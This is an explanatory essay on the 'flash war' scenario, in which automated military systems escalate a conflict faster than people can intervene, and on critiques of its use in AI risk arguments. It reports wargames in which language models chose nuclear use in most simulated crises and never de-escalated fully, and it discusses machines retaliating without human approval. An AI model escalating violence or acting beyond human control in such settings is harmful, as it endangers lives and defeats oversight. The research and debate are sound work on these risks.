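# Criticisms of the flash war scenario and of its use in AI risk arguments

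## The flash war scenario and the AI risk argument built on it

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which automated military systems on opposing sides attack and counterattack faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes and automated trading played a part. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, popularised the idea. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, later used it in its argument that competition over AI could cause a catastrophe. No such war has happened, so the debate is about whether machines could plausibly draw two countries into a large conflict, or greatly escalate a small one, before anyone with authority could stop them.

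Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Accidental escalation results from an act that no one with authority intended, such as a missile launch caused by a software fault. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. For example, a government might order a strike that it regards as limited, and the other side might mistake it for the start of a general war. A flash war could involve both kinds of escalation. A malfunction might cause the first shot, and a system working exactly as designed might return fire.

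Scharre was using the phrase "flash war" by April 2015, in a speech to diplomats that CNAS published as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Most of the discussion there had been about how autonomous weapons would behave during a war, and Scharre wanted the delegates to consider whether such weapons could help to start one. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), published early the next year, set out the reasoning at length for defence professionals. The idea reached a wider public in 2018 through his Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and his book *Army of None*, which Klare (2018) called essential reading in a review.

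By November 2018 the term had begun to take on a broader meaning. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article with a fictional "flash war" in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Here the term describes a war that its participants do not understand, rather than one that machines conduct before anyone can stop them.

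### What the person beside the machine can do

Scharre sorts automated systems by how much control operators have while the system is running. With a human in the loop, the system performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues on its own while the operator supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the operator can't supervise or stop it in time to make a difference.

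These labels apply to tasks, so different labels can apply to the same machine. A self-driving car brakes and changes lanes by itself while a passenger chooses the destination. Homing missiles and torpedoes have steered themselves for more than seventy years, but a person has almost always picked the target. An autonomous weapon, as the term is used here, would also pick the target.

Some weapons already do this within narrow limits. Scharre told the diplomats at the CNAS presentation that at least 30 countries operate air and missile defences with an automatic mode, because a salvo of incoming rockets could overwhelm a human crew. People supervise these systems, usually from close by, and can disable them physically if the software stops responding.

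Scharre compares the risks by what he calls damage potential, the harm a system could do between the moment it begins to fail and the moment someone corrects it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task and the length of the delay. This is why he worries so much about machine speed, meaning action and reaction faster than a person can follow and approve. An operator who needs half a minute to understand a fault offers little protection against a system that can cause its worst damage in one second. Scharre likens such an operator to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a motorway, who has a steering wheel but is in practice a passenger.

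### How the scenario unfolds

The flash war scenario starts with a motive for militaries to automate. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in May 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, even if they made bad ones. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, treats this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. One military automates to shorten its reaction time, and its rival, now slower and more exposed, automates to catch up. Neither gains a lasting advantage, and both have less control over their forces than before.

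Scharre denies that an AI arms race exists in the usual sense of runaway military spending, and cites an estimate that AI research and development accounted for about 0.7 percent of the US defence budget in fiscal year 2020. But a competition in speed can arise without such spending, because it requires only that each side fears being slower.

A military can test its weapons in its own exercises, but it cannot test how they will interact with the enemy's actual software, because rivals do not share their algorithms. Scharre relies here on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that rare failures become inevitable with enough use in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly and directly forces a change in another.

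His military example is the US Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries operating and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 sorties, there were millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft, so even a very low error rate was enough to kill people. In war, failures can also come from an enemy who tries to hack a weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable behaviour. Civilian engineers rarely face this on the same scale, since everyone at a nuclear power plant, Scharre observes, wants the plant to run safely.

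Then an error or an unexpected interaction draws a response. Scharre gave a small example in a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Army of None* (2018). China had recently seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea, then returned it and blamed a low-ranking sailor. Scharre imagined a Chinese robot trying to seize the next drone, and the drone having instructions to shoot anything that tried to grab it. The two machines could exchange fire without an officer on either side deciding to.

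Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a human crew might handle the same encounter better because people can work with vague orders. A commander can tell a ship's captain to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and the captain will work out what that means when the situation arises. Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

Finally, no outside authority can halt a flash war. After the flash crash, regulators strengthened the stock market's circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast. "There is no referee to call time-out in war," Scharre told his audience at the Carnegie Council. A financial regulator can pause trading for everyone at once, but states would have to agree on a pause among themselves. A hotline would be of limited help because a government that had launched an attack would deny it, so the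 other side could learn nothing from a denial. Scharre concludes that militaries must build their own fail-safes before a crisis.

### How soon, and how likely

Scharre's own claims are more modest than the phrase "flash war" suggests. In the 2018 talk he said that a flash war at the physical level was "probably not that plausible". Ships, aircraft and ground robots take time to move, so people could begin to react. He worried much more about cyberspace, where programs can interact in milliseconds and militaries have strong reasons to automate.

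Scharre also expects the change to be slow. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his later book *Four Battlegrounds*, he describes a gradual shift, probably over decades, towards a battlefield that moves too fast for human judgement, and he calls that outcome unlikely in the near or even the medium term. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in October 2025, he again said that it "might take several decades". He described a future with swarms of thousands of drones along an entire front, where commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, can change the general instructions but cannot intervene in real time.

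He also does not think militaries are eager to get there. Officers want weapons they can trust and forces they can control, and he sees this as a real pressure against the race for speed. He thinks success on the battlefield will decide the matter in the end.

The 2015 speech raised the possibility that machines might help start a war. In the *Four Battlegrounds* extract, Scharre allows that people may still choose whether to begin a conflict, but fears that they could then lose the ability to limit or end it. Evidence that governments rarely stumble into war would therefore count heavily against the idea that machines could start a war, but much less against the idea that they could widen one that people had started.

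### The CAIS argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for CAIS and for a general readership. They sort the dangers of AI into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and AI systems that escape control. The flash war belongs to the part on races, in section 3.1, which deals with military competition. Its reasoning runs over several pages and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

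1. Competition forces delegation. AI quickens the pace of combat, people fall behind, and militaries hand over decisions that they would have preferred to keep.
2. Automatic retaliation turns errors into attacks. If several countries let machines strike back without approval, a false alarm in one of them produces a real attack, which sets off the others.
3. Errors in automated systems can spread faster than people can react, as the flash crash of 2010 showed.
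4. The harm could be catastrophic. Share prices recovered quickly after the crash, but the victims of a war would not.
5. Countries that automate their defences against one another therefore risk a flash war, and with it a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a calculation to answer the objection that no sane government would take such a gamble. Leaders might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, and that restraint carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If they see defeat as the end of their country, they may accept the 10 percent risk, even though the whole world shares it. The percentages are invented to illustrate a collective action problem, in which each side's reasonable choice leaves everyone worse off.

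Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency project that a leak exposed in 2014, as evidence of a willingness to automate retaliation. It was meant to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and reports suggested that a later version could strike back without human involvement. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and argue that an AI in his place could have triggered a nuclear war.

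A catastrophic risk threatens harm on a very large scale, while an existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. When the authors introduce the flash war, they claim only that the harm could be catastrophic. The existential claim comes from the surrounding pages, where they warn that conflicts could grow to a scale that threatens humanity's survival and that automated retaliation would be especially dangerous if it extended to nuclear launches. An exchange between drones or computer networks would not threaten humanity's survival unless it drew in weapons as destructive as nuclear ones.

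The paper then illustrates the argument with a short story, "Automated Warfare", introduced as "a hypothetical path to disaster". Militaries begin by asking AI systems for advice and find it better than their own judgement. International tension rises, and a new technology makes surprise attacks swifter and harder to detect. Officials fear that an enemy could cripple them before they could respond, so they reluctantly give the machines more and more control over retaliation, knowing that a malfunction could start a war. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

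One day a single AI system mistakenly detects an attack and immediately "retaliates". The other side's systems strike back, and waves of automated strikes follow. The people in charge cannot find the cause because the AI systems are opaque. By the time they learn how the war began, it is over, and both sides have suffered devastating losses.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the danger "inadvertent escalation caused by system malfunctions", but under the definitions above, the false launch is accidental escalation because nobody with authority intended it. The leaders' only deliberate choice is to delegate retaliation, which they do long before the crisis, and no one makes any decisions once the shooting starts. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assign the story a probability, and they say that some of the catastrophes in their overview are more likely than others. They describe their method as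 asking what could go wrong before it does.

The argument remains in use. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety that surveys AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) compare autonomous weapons in combat with trading algorithms and warn that violence could escalate before people intervene. They add that weapons that each pass their own tests could still cause a disaster together. In one caption they imagine automated retaliation repeating the 2010 crash "with missiles instead of stocks". They treat a link to nuclear arsenals as an especially severe case, which is consistent with their use of "catastrophic" only for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population.

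Few critics address the flash war scenario by name. Most of the relevant objections come from broader work on escalation, military command and financial markets. These objections concern whether wars escalate without a political decision, whether humans keep control of the decisions that matter, and whether a stock market crash is good evidence for a military or existential catastrophe.

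## Whether wars escalate without a political decision

In a flash war, an error grows into a war that nobody has chosen. Many scholars of war would object that wars do not start this way. A missile launched by mistake may sink a ship, but war follows only if the government that lost the ship decides to treat the launch as the start of one. That government could instead demand an apology, hit back once and stop, or say nothing. Its choice will depend on what it wants, what it fears and what it believes the other side intended. On this view, new weapons can affect war by changing these political calculations, but someone still has to decide to fight.

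The Cuban Missile Crisis came close to testing whether a war can escalate without a political decision. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites the incident because it nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defence sites. President Kennedy did not retaliate for the first loss, but he told his advisers that the United States should destroy those sites if more of its planes came under fire. Even at such a dangerous moment, the outcome of the unauthorised attack still depended on Kennedy's decision.

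### Why leaders seldom fight over an accident

Bargaining theories of war explain why leaders usually hold back. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory, A would win a war with probability *p*, and the losses from fighting would equal a share *a* of the territory's value for A and *b* for B. A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than *p* − *a* of the territory, and B would rather settle if A gets less than *p* + *b*. If the odds are even and each side's losses would equal a fifth of the territory's value, both would prefer any split between 30:70 and 70:30 to war.

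A first-strike advantage narrows this range. If attacking first raises a country's chance of winning by *f*, the limits become *p* + *f* − *a* and *p* − *f* + *b*, and no peaceful split remains once 2*f* exceeds *a* + *b*. In the example, a first-strike advantage of 10 percentage points still leaves every split between 40:60 and 60:40. Above 20 points, no split satisfies both sides. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, concludes that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, though smaller ones can contribute to wars that have other causes. Faster, automated forces might well increase the advantage of striking first. But war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that a first strike would look worthwhile only if it removed most of the enemy's ability to retaliate.

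The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that countries almost never start pre-emptive wars, meaning wars begun in the belief that an attack on them is imminent. A false alarm would produce roughly the same belief. An essay published by the Carnegie Council gives his count as three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the essay, such wars are rare because governments can seldom tell whether an opponent's mobilisation is aggressive or defensive. Reiter's count suggests that leaders who see signs of an attack usually wait, but the exceptions can be very large wars, as the First World War was.

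Some theorists hold that war becomes more likely whenever attacking is easier than defending, which would make fast weapons dangerous whatever leaders intended. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), calls the evidence for this theory "decidedly mixed". In the theory's favour, the great powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest hard, and neighbouring states have fought far more often than distant ones.

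In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge examined three Cold War cases and largely rejected the idea that new technology is a primary and independent cause of escalation that would otherwise not have occurred. She describes technology as an intervening variable, which helps to carry out or shape a decision that has other causes. One of her cases is MC 48, NATO's 1954 strategy, which relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. According to the account of this case in South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, NATO made the threat while the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. By the time the technology had caught up, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weapons drove escalation.

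An article in South Asian Voices applies the same reasoning to the 2019 crisis, in which India launched airstrikes inside Pakistan. India's prime minister later lamented that the air force had lacked the advanced Rafale fighter, but the government had ordered the strikes without it. The article is less sure that Cold War lessons fully apply to India and Pakistan. The two countries share a border and distrust each other deeply, so a weapon that seems to favor striking first could frighten them more than it would have frightened Washington or Moscow.

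Talmadge's argument is about emerging technology in general, and Reiter wrote twenty years before Scharre gave his speech on flash wars. Their evidence counts strongly against the idea that leaders will stumble into war merely because their weapons are fast, but people made the decisions in every case they studied.

### The record of accidents

Even Scharre, who warns of flash wars, has co-written a paper that supports the historical claim at the centre of the objection. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write that there are "no known instances of accidental war", and that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. Scharre's warning therefore does not depend on a claim that accidents have caused wars before. Horowitz and colleagues give part of the explanation, which is that nuclear-armed states know an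 unintended escalation could be catastrophic and have spent vast sums to make one less likely.

Drone incidents suggest that leaders may be especially forgiving when they lose only a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, which he said made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. Lin-Greenberg also cites two incidents from 2015. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone that October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Iran and Turkey fired deliberately, so these incidents differ from the accident in the flash war scenario, but they are evidence about the next step, when a government decides how much an attack matters.

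To find out why the responses differ so much, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 participants who had military experience. Teams of three to five people acted as American planners during a crisis between two invented countries, one of them a US ally. A missile had destroyed a US reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three received the same scenario, except that the aircraft had carried a crew of four, who all died.

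None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the others did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and some joked about the loss. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers on a similar scenario, offering five responses from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

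This bears closely on Scharre's example of an American drone and a Chinese robot that exchange fire at sea. If officers on both sides reacted as these participants did, the two governments would argue over the lost machines rather than escalate. However, Lin-Greenberg's sample was small, entirely American, and included no civilian leaders. He also notes that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, and that a government that expects no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down, an effect he found in a further wargame. Most importantly, his teams had half an hour to talk, and no software had already fired back on their behalf.

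In a more recent case, Kuwaiti forces shot down American F-15 fighters during the 2026 war with Iran, and Kuwait and the United States did not go to war over it. But the two countries are allies, and neither had reason to suspect the other of starting a military campaign against it. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how rivals who already expect an attack would respond.

### What a shorter delay would change

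Defenders of the scenario can reply that each of these incidents left time for a decision. Kennedy met with his advisers, and Trump could wait for the facts about the drone. Machine speed would remove that time. In the scenario of Hendrycks and colleagues, the second country's systems return fire before its leaders know about the first shot. By the time those leaders begin to deliberate, both sides have suffered damage and the opponent's weapons are still firing, so the leaders are no longer deciding whether to forgive one strange incident.

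The reply also shows that the phrase "political decision" is ambiguous. Leaders who authorise automatic retaliation have made a political decision, but they made it in advance. The bargaining model assumes that someone compares the available settlement with the expected results of war, and a program that returns fire when a sensor reading passes a threshold makes no such comparison. The model can still explain why a government would be reluctant to install the program and why it would want to stop the fighting afterwards, but not how the program would behave in between.

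Inadvertent escalation, unlike accidental war, has happened. Horowitz and colleagues say that both crises and wars have escalated unintentionally. One example, which is on Reiter's list, is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American leaders chose to advance through North Korea and did not expect China to intervene on a large scale. Both governments made political decisions, and the United States still got a larger war than it had intended. So even when escalation involves political decisions, the result may be one that nobody wanted.

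Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, accepts the bargaining theorists' view that a new capability affects escalation only as far as it changes what each side expects of the other in battle, but argues that AI could make those expectations worse. A country might see an opponent's defensive system as a threat to its nuclear forces and respond aggressively, and the opponent might mistake that response for unprovoked hostility. Such spirals are old, but Johnson expects digital technology to speed them up and leave less time and fewer options for de-escalating.

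Horowitz and colleagues describe similar dangers more concretely. An autonomous weapon might hit a command network that the weapon's designers thought served only conventional forces but that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. A defensive cyber program might stray into the same kind of network. A third country might hack one side's weapon and use it against the other side, whose leaders would have little time to work out who was responsible. In all three cases, the victim could reasonably mistake the act for a deliberate attack on its nuclear deterrent, the kind of attack governments are least likely to overlook.

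They do not conclude that automation will make nuclear war more likely overall. Better processing of sensor data could give leaders more time by showing them that no surprise attack is under way. They also doubt that AI will soon let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a single strike, because the attacker would have to find and hit almost every missile submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same moment. But fear alone could do harm, because a government that believed its deterrent was at risk might raise its alert level or hand launch authority to others.

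*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), which criticizes AI alarmism, argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision and that no leader would surrender it to a machine. Yet it also warns of a "Flash War", meaning a war that people start because they had too little time to think. The essay points out that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban Missile Crisis and discarded them later. If hypersonic missiles cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes, leaders may not have time to reconsider. Unlike in the CAIS story, a person still decides, but the time pressure weakens the assumption that a political decision will be a considered one.

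### What wargames can add

The wargame closest to the flash war scenario appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, a report from the American research organisation RAND. The game simulated a conventional conflict involving both people and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

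The game illustrates how a player who raises a system's autonomy to look determined also gives up some ability to back down. Arguments about malfunctions tend to miss this risk. Wong and colleagues add that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. But they call their report exploratory and recommend games with other scenarios. One game can show that a path to escalation makes sense to its players, but not how often real governments would take it. The result also depends on how the game's designers expected autonomous weapons to behave.

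The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reached a more reassuring result and addressed "flash wars" by name. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games held in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, in a crisis with a nuclear rival, Purple State, over one of Green's allies. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had adopted AI.

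Purple followed a script that grew more violent over three rounds, from a crisis over territory to a limited missile strike that killed four of Green's military advisers, and then to conventional attacks on Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly in the severity of their choices or in how likely they thought their military responses were to lead to nuclear escalation. In each group, more than 60 percent of the players combined several kinds of pressure.

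One difference appeared after the large conventional attacks of the third round, when players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive military responses, though still short of nuclear weapons. Some argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS suggests that ignorance of a rival's systems could cause inadvertent escalation if governments strike harder to compensate for what they do not know. This supports Scharre's worry about secret algorithms, although people made the decisions to escalate in the game.

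CSIS considers a flash war possible but gives two reasons to doubt that one would happen. Wars are rare, so an algorithm trained on past events would tend to treat war as unlikely, and senior leaders are unlikely to hand all their decisions to software in a crisis. The first reason applies to systems that estimate probabilities from history, but hardly to a missile defence or cyber program that follows a fixed rule for returning fire. The second was true of the game by design, because the players made all of Green's decisions and had time to discuss them.

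For the same reason, the lack of a difference between the groups reveals little about machine speed. The experiment varied what players knew about their rival's AI, but both groups faced a rival that had it. With 29 players, only a large difference was likely to be statistically significant. Jensen, Atalan and Macias, who wrote the study, acknowledge that they need more participants and a wider range of AI capabilities. Their games are useful evidence that experienced officials do not become reckless merely because a rival has AI, but not evidence of what those officials would do after an automatic exchange of fire.

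Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games built to simulate combat to answer questions about deterrence or the control of escalation. Military and political questions require different information, and a game that handles one well may handle the other badly. This warning applies equally to alarming and reassuring wargame results.

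*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a simulation from King's College London in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

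Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the affected model was told that this was a mistake. Its opponent had to determine whether the attack was deliberate, as a government would after a malfunction on the other side.

The models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulated crises (20 of 21 games), a result that made headlines and that AI Frontiers repeats. Payne also reports that strategic nuclear attack was rare, so most of the nuclear use must have been more limited. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit, and one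 model that had seemed passive became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat by a deadline.

Payne's study is about how models reason in a crisis, and its games did not run at machine speed. Both sides moved once per turn after lengthy written deliberation, so the escalation came from the models' choices rather than from a lack of time to think. Giving such a system longer to consider would not necessarily make it more cautious, a worry that the debate over reaction times can obscure. Payne also cites similar evidence from 2024, when Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. They found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to the wording of the scenario.

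These results don't give the probability that a real government would use nuclear weapons. The models had no real country at stake, and developers have since replaced all three with more capable ones. The 95 percent figure would carry over only if leaders gave a model control of the decision or followed its advice against their own judgement. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. The strongest lesson for governments considering AI advisers is that a model can produce pages of sophisticated strategic argument and still recommend escalation where experienced people would try to de-escalate.

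## Whether humans keep control of the decisions that matter

Many sceptics doubt that any government would hand a decision about war to a machine. They argue that militaries may automate much of the fighting and still leave people in charge of the choices that turn an incident into a war.

Tactical engagements are different from decisions to start or widen a war, although the same event can trigger both. A ship's defences shooting down an incoming missile is a tactical engagement. If the software then strikes the base that launched the missile, it has widened the war. The CAIS story requires automated decisions to start or widen a war, because its machines retaliate against another country. Scharre's drone encounter requires only automated tactical engagements, but it remains a skirmish unless someone or something widens it.

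### Why leaders would keep the decision

One prominent statement of the sceptics' case is the June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers by Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology and a strategist at the think tank New America. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) created the site and announced it in 2025 in its *AI Safety Newsletter 51*. CAIS also funds the site, and Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the CAIS paper, is editor-in-chief, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Dan Hendrycks*. Singer wrote as a guest, so his views are not necessarily those of CAIS.

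Singer mainly argues that political leaders would be unwilling to hand important decisions to AI. Leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, and he finds it implausible that a president would defer to software even on a Supreme Court nomination. Voters would punish anyone who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war. Authoritarian rulers guard their authority even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can order a nuclear launch.

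Singer also thinks militaries would gain little from automating nuclear decisions. AI helps them find moving targets, hit them quickly and check whether the strike worked, but nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners have already chosen. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is probably *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined requests the military had published. But a military is unlikely to advertise a plan to automate its nuclear command, so the absence of such requests is weak evidence.

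Michael Horowitz co-wrote the 2019 nuclear study with Scharre and Velez-Green and worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict and that militaries want full control over their most destructive weapons. Militaries also want reliable weapons, and an early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are so few real ones.

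His central argument concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident in this ability can wait when its sensors indicate a launch. Waiting avoids a war if the warning is false, and the surviving forces can still respond if it is true. Automation would save this government time it does not need and would add new ways to fail. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in a first strike has much more reason to automate.

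Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could feel this temptation. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. His argument is therefore most reassuring for states with the most secure arsenals. A single insecure state with automated retaliation could turn a false alarm into a real attack, even if its opponent kept people in charge of the response.

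Horowitz and Singer disagree about autocrats. Singer expects them to be especially unwilling to delegate. Horowitz agrees that they want to centralise power, but points out that they often distrust their own soldiers. A machine that reliably carries out the ruler's orders removes the need for officers who might refuse. An autocrat who automated the execution of a launch order but kept the decision to give it would fit both arguments. The danger would come if the ruler also wrote the order in advance, to take effect under certain conditions.

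The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, after detecting a nuclear attack it would check for a response from the General Staff. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Even so, it is a serious problem for Singer's claim that leaders would never give up the decision, because they may do so out of fear that they will be dead when it has to be made.

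Singer also considers it very unlikely that a leader would consult an AI about a nuclear strike. A commenter on his essay asked whether a leader would really ignore the best-informed adviser available. Leaders who would never let an AI make the decision might still want its advice, and the AI could then influence them without any formal authority.

### What the rules cover

The existing rules are strictest about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop, according to Singer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Singer thinks agreeing was easy because neither would have considered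 letting AI control it. If so, the agreement is good evidence of what leaders want, but it has not yet stopped anyone from giving AI that control.

Horowitz lists France, Britain, China and the United States as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. The list does not include Russia, North Korea or Pakistan, the three countries he thinks might be tempted to automate. He suggests that states could agree to ban automatic triggers for nuclear use, but he expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign.

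For other weapons, the main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy rather than law, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

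The 2023 text exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, even though Scharre considers a flash war most plausible in cyberspace. The nuclear pledges don't cover cyberattacks either, unless an attack affects a nuclear decision. An automatic cyber counterattack of the kind MonsterMind reportedly might have carried out could therefore widen a conflict without breaking any of these rules.

Those who fear a flash war reply that competition will erode even the rules that do apply. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from planning campaigns to executing strikes. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" in a speech that CNN quoted and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduced. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling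 behind in case it had to fight China. This is the competitive pressure that CAIS describes, although so far it has mostly led to faster planning and targeting rather than automatic retaliation.

Horowitz explains how speed at the tactical level could still affect the highest decisions. If conventional war becomes fast enough, leaders may fear that they will lose before they can make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, firing before the enemy's warheads land, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Both steps would leave less time to discover that a warning was false, even though neither gives AI control of a nuclear weapon. Leaders who sincerely want to keep people in charge could adopt either one.

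### Approval without control

A rule that requires human approval achieves little if the person approves whatever the machine recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Those who had it missed events it didn't flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments, which were fully reliable.

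Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the problem in a national security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public rather than trained officers, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Still, the result suggests that a military would be at particular risk of trusting AI too much just after introducing new AI tools, when many of its staff can use them but haven't yet learned when to doubt them.

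Chatbots may add to the problem because they explain themselves fluently. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which users of language models checked the results less and less. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

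### Targeting in Iran and Ukraine

The 2026 war with Iran offers much better evidence about tactical decisions than earlier wars did. According to a Washington Post account cited by Air Force Times, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Singer puts the US total for the first four weeks at more than 10,000. Iran also used AI to track and target ships and helicopters.

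Such a pace does not prove that human checks were a formality. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which seven people on duty at all times could complete in a day, but the military would need enough people who can do the work. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI targeting project, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017.

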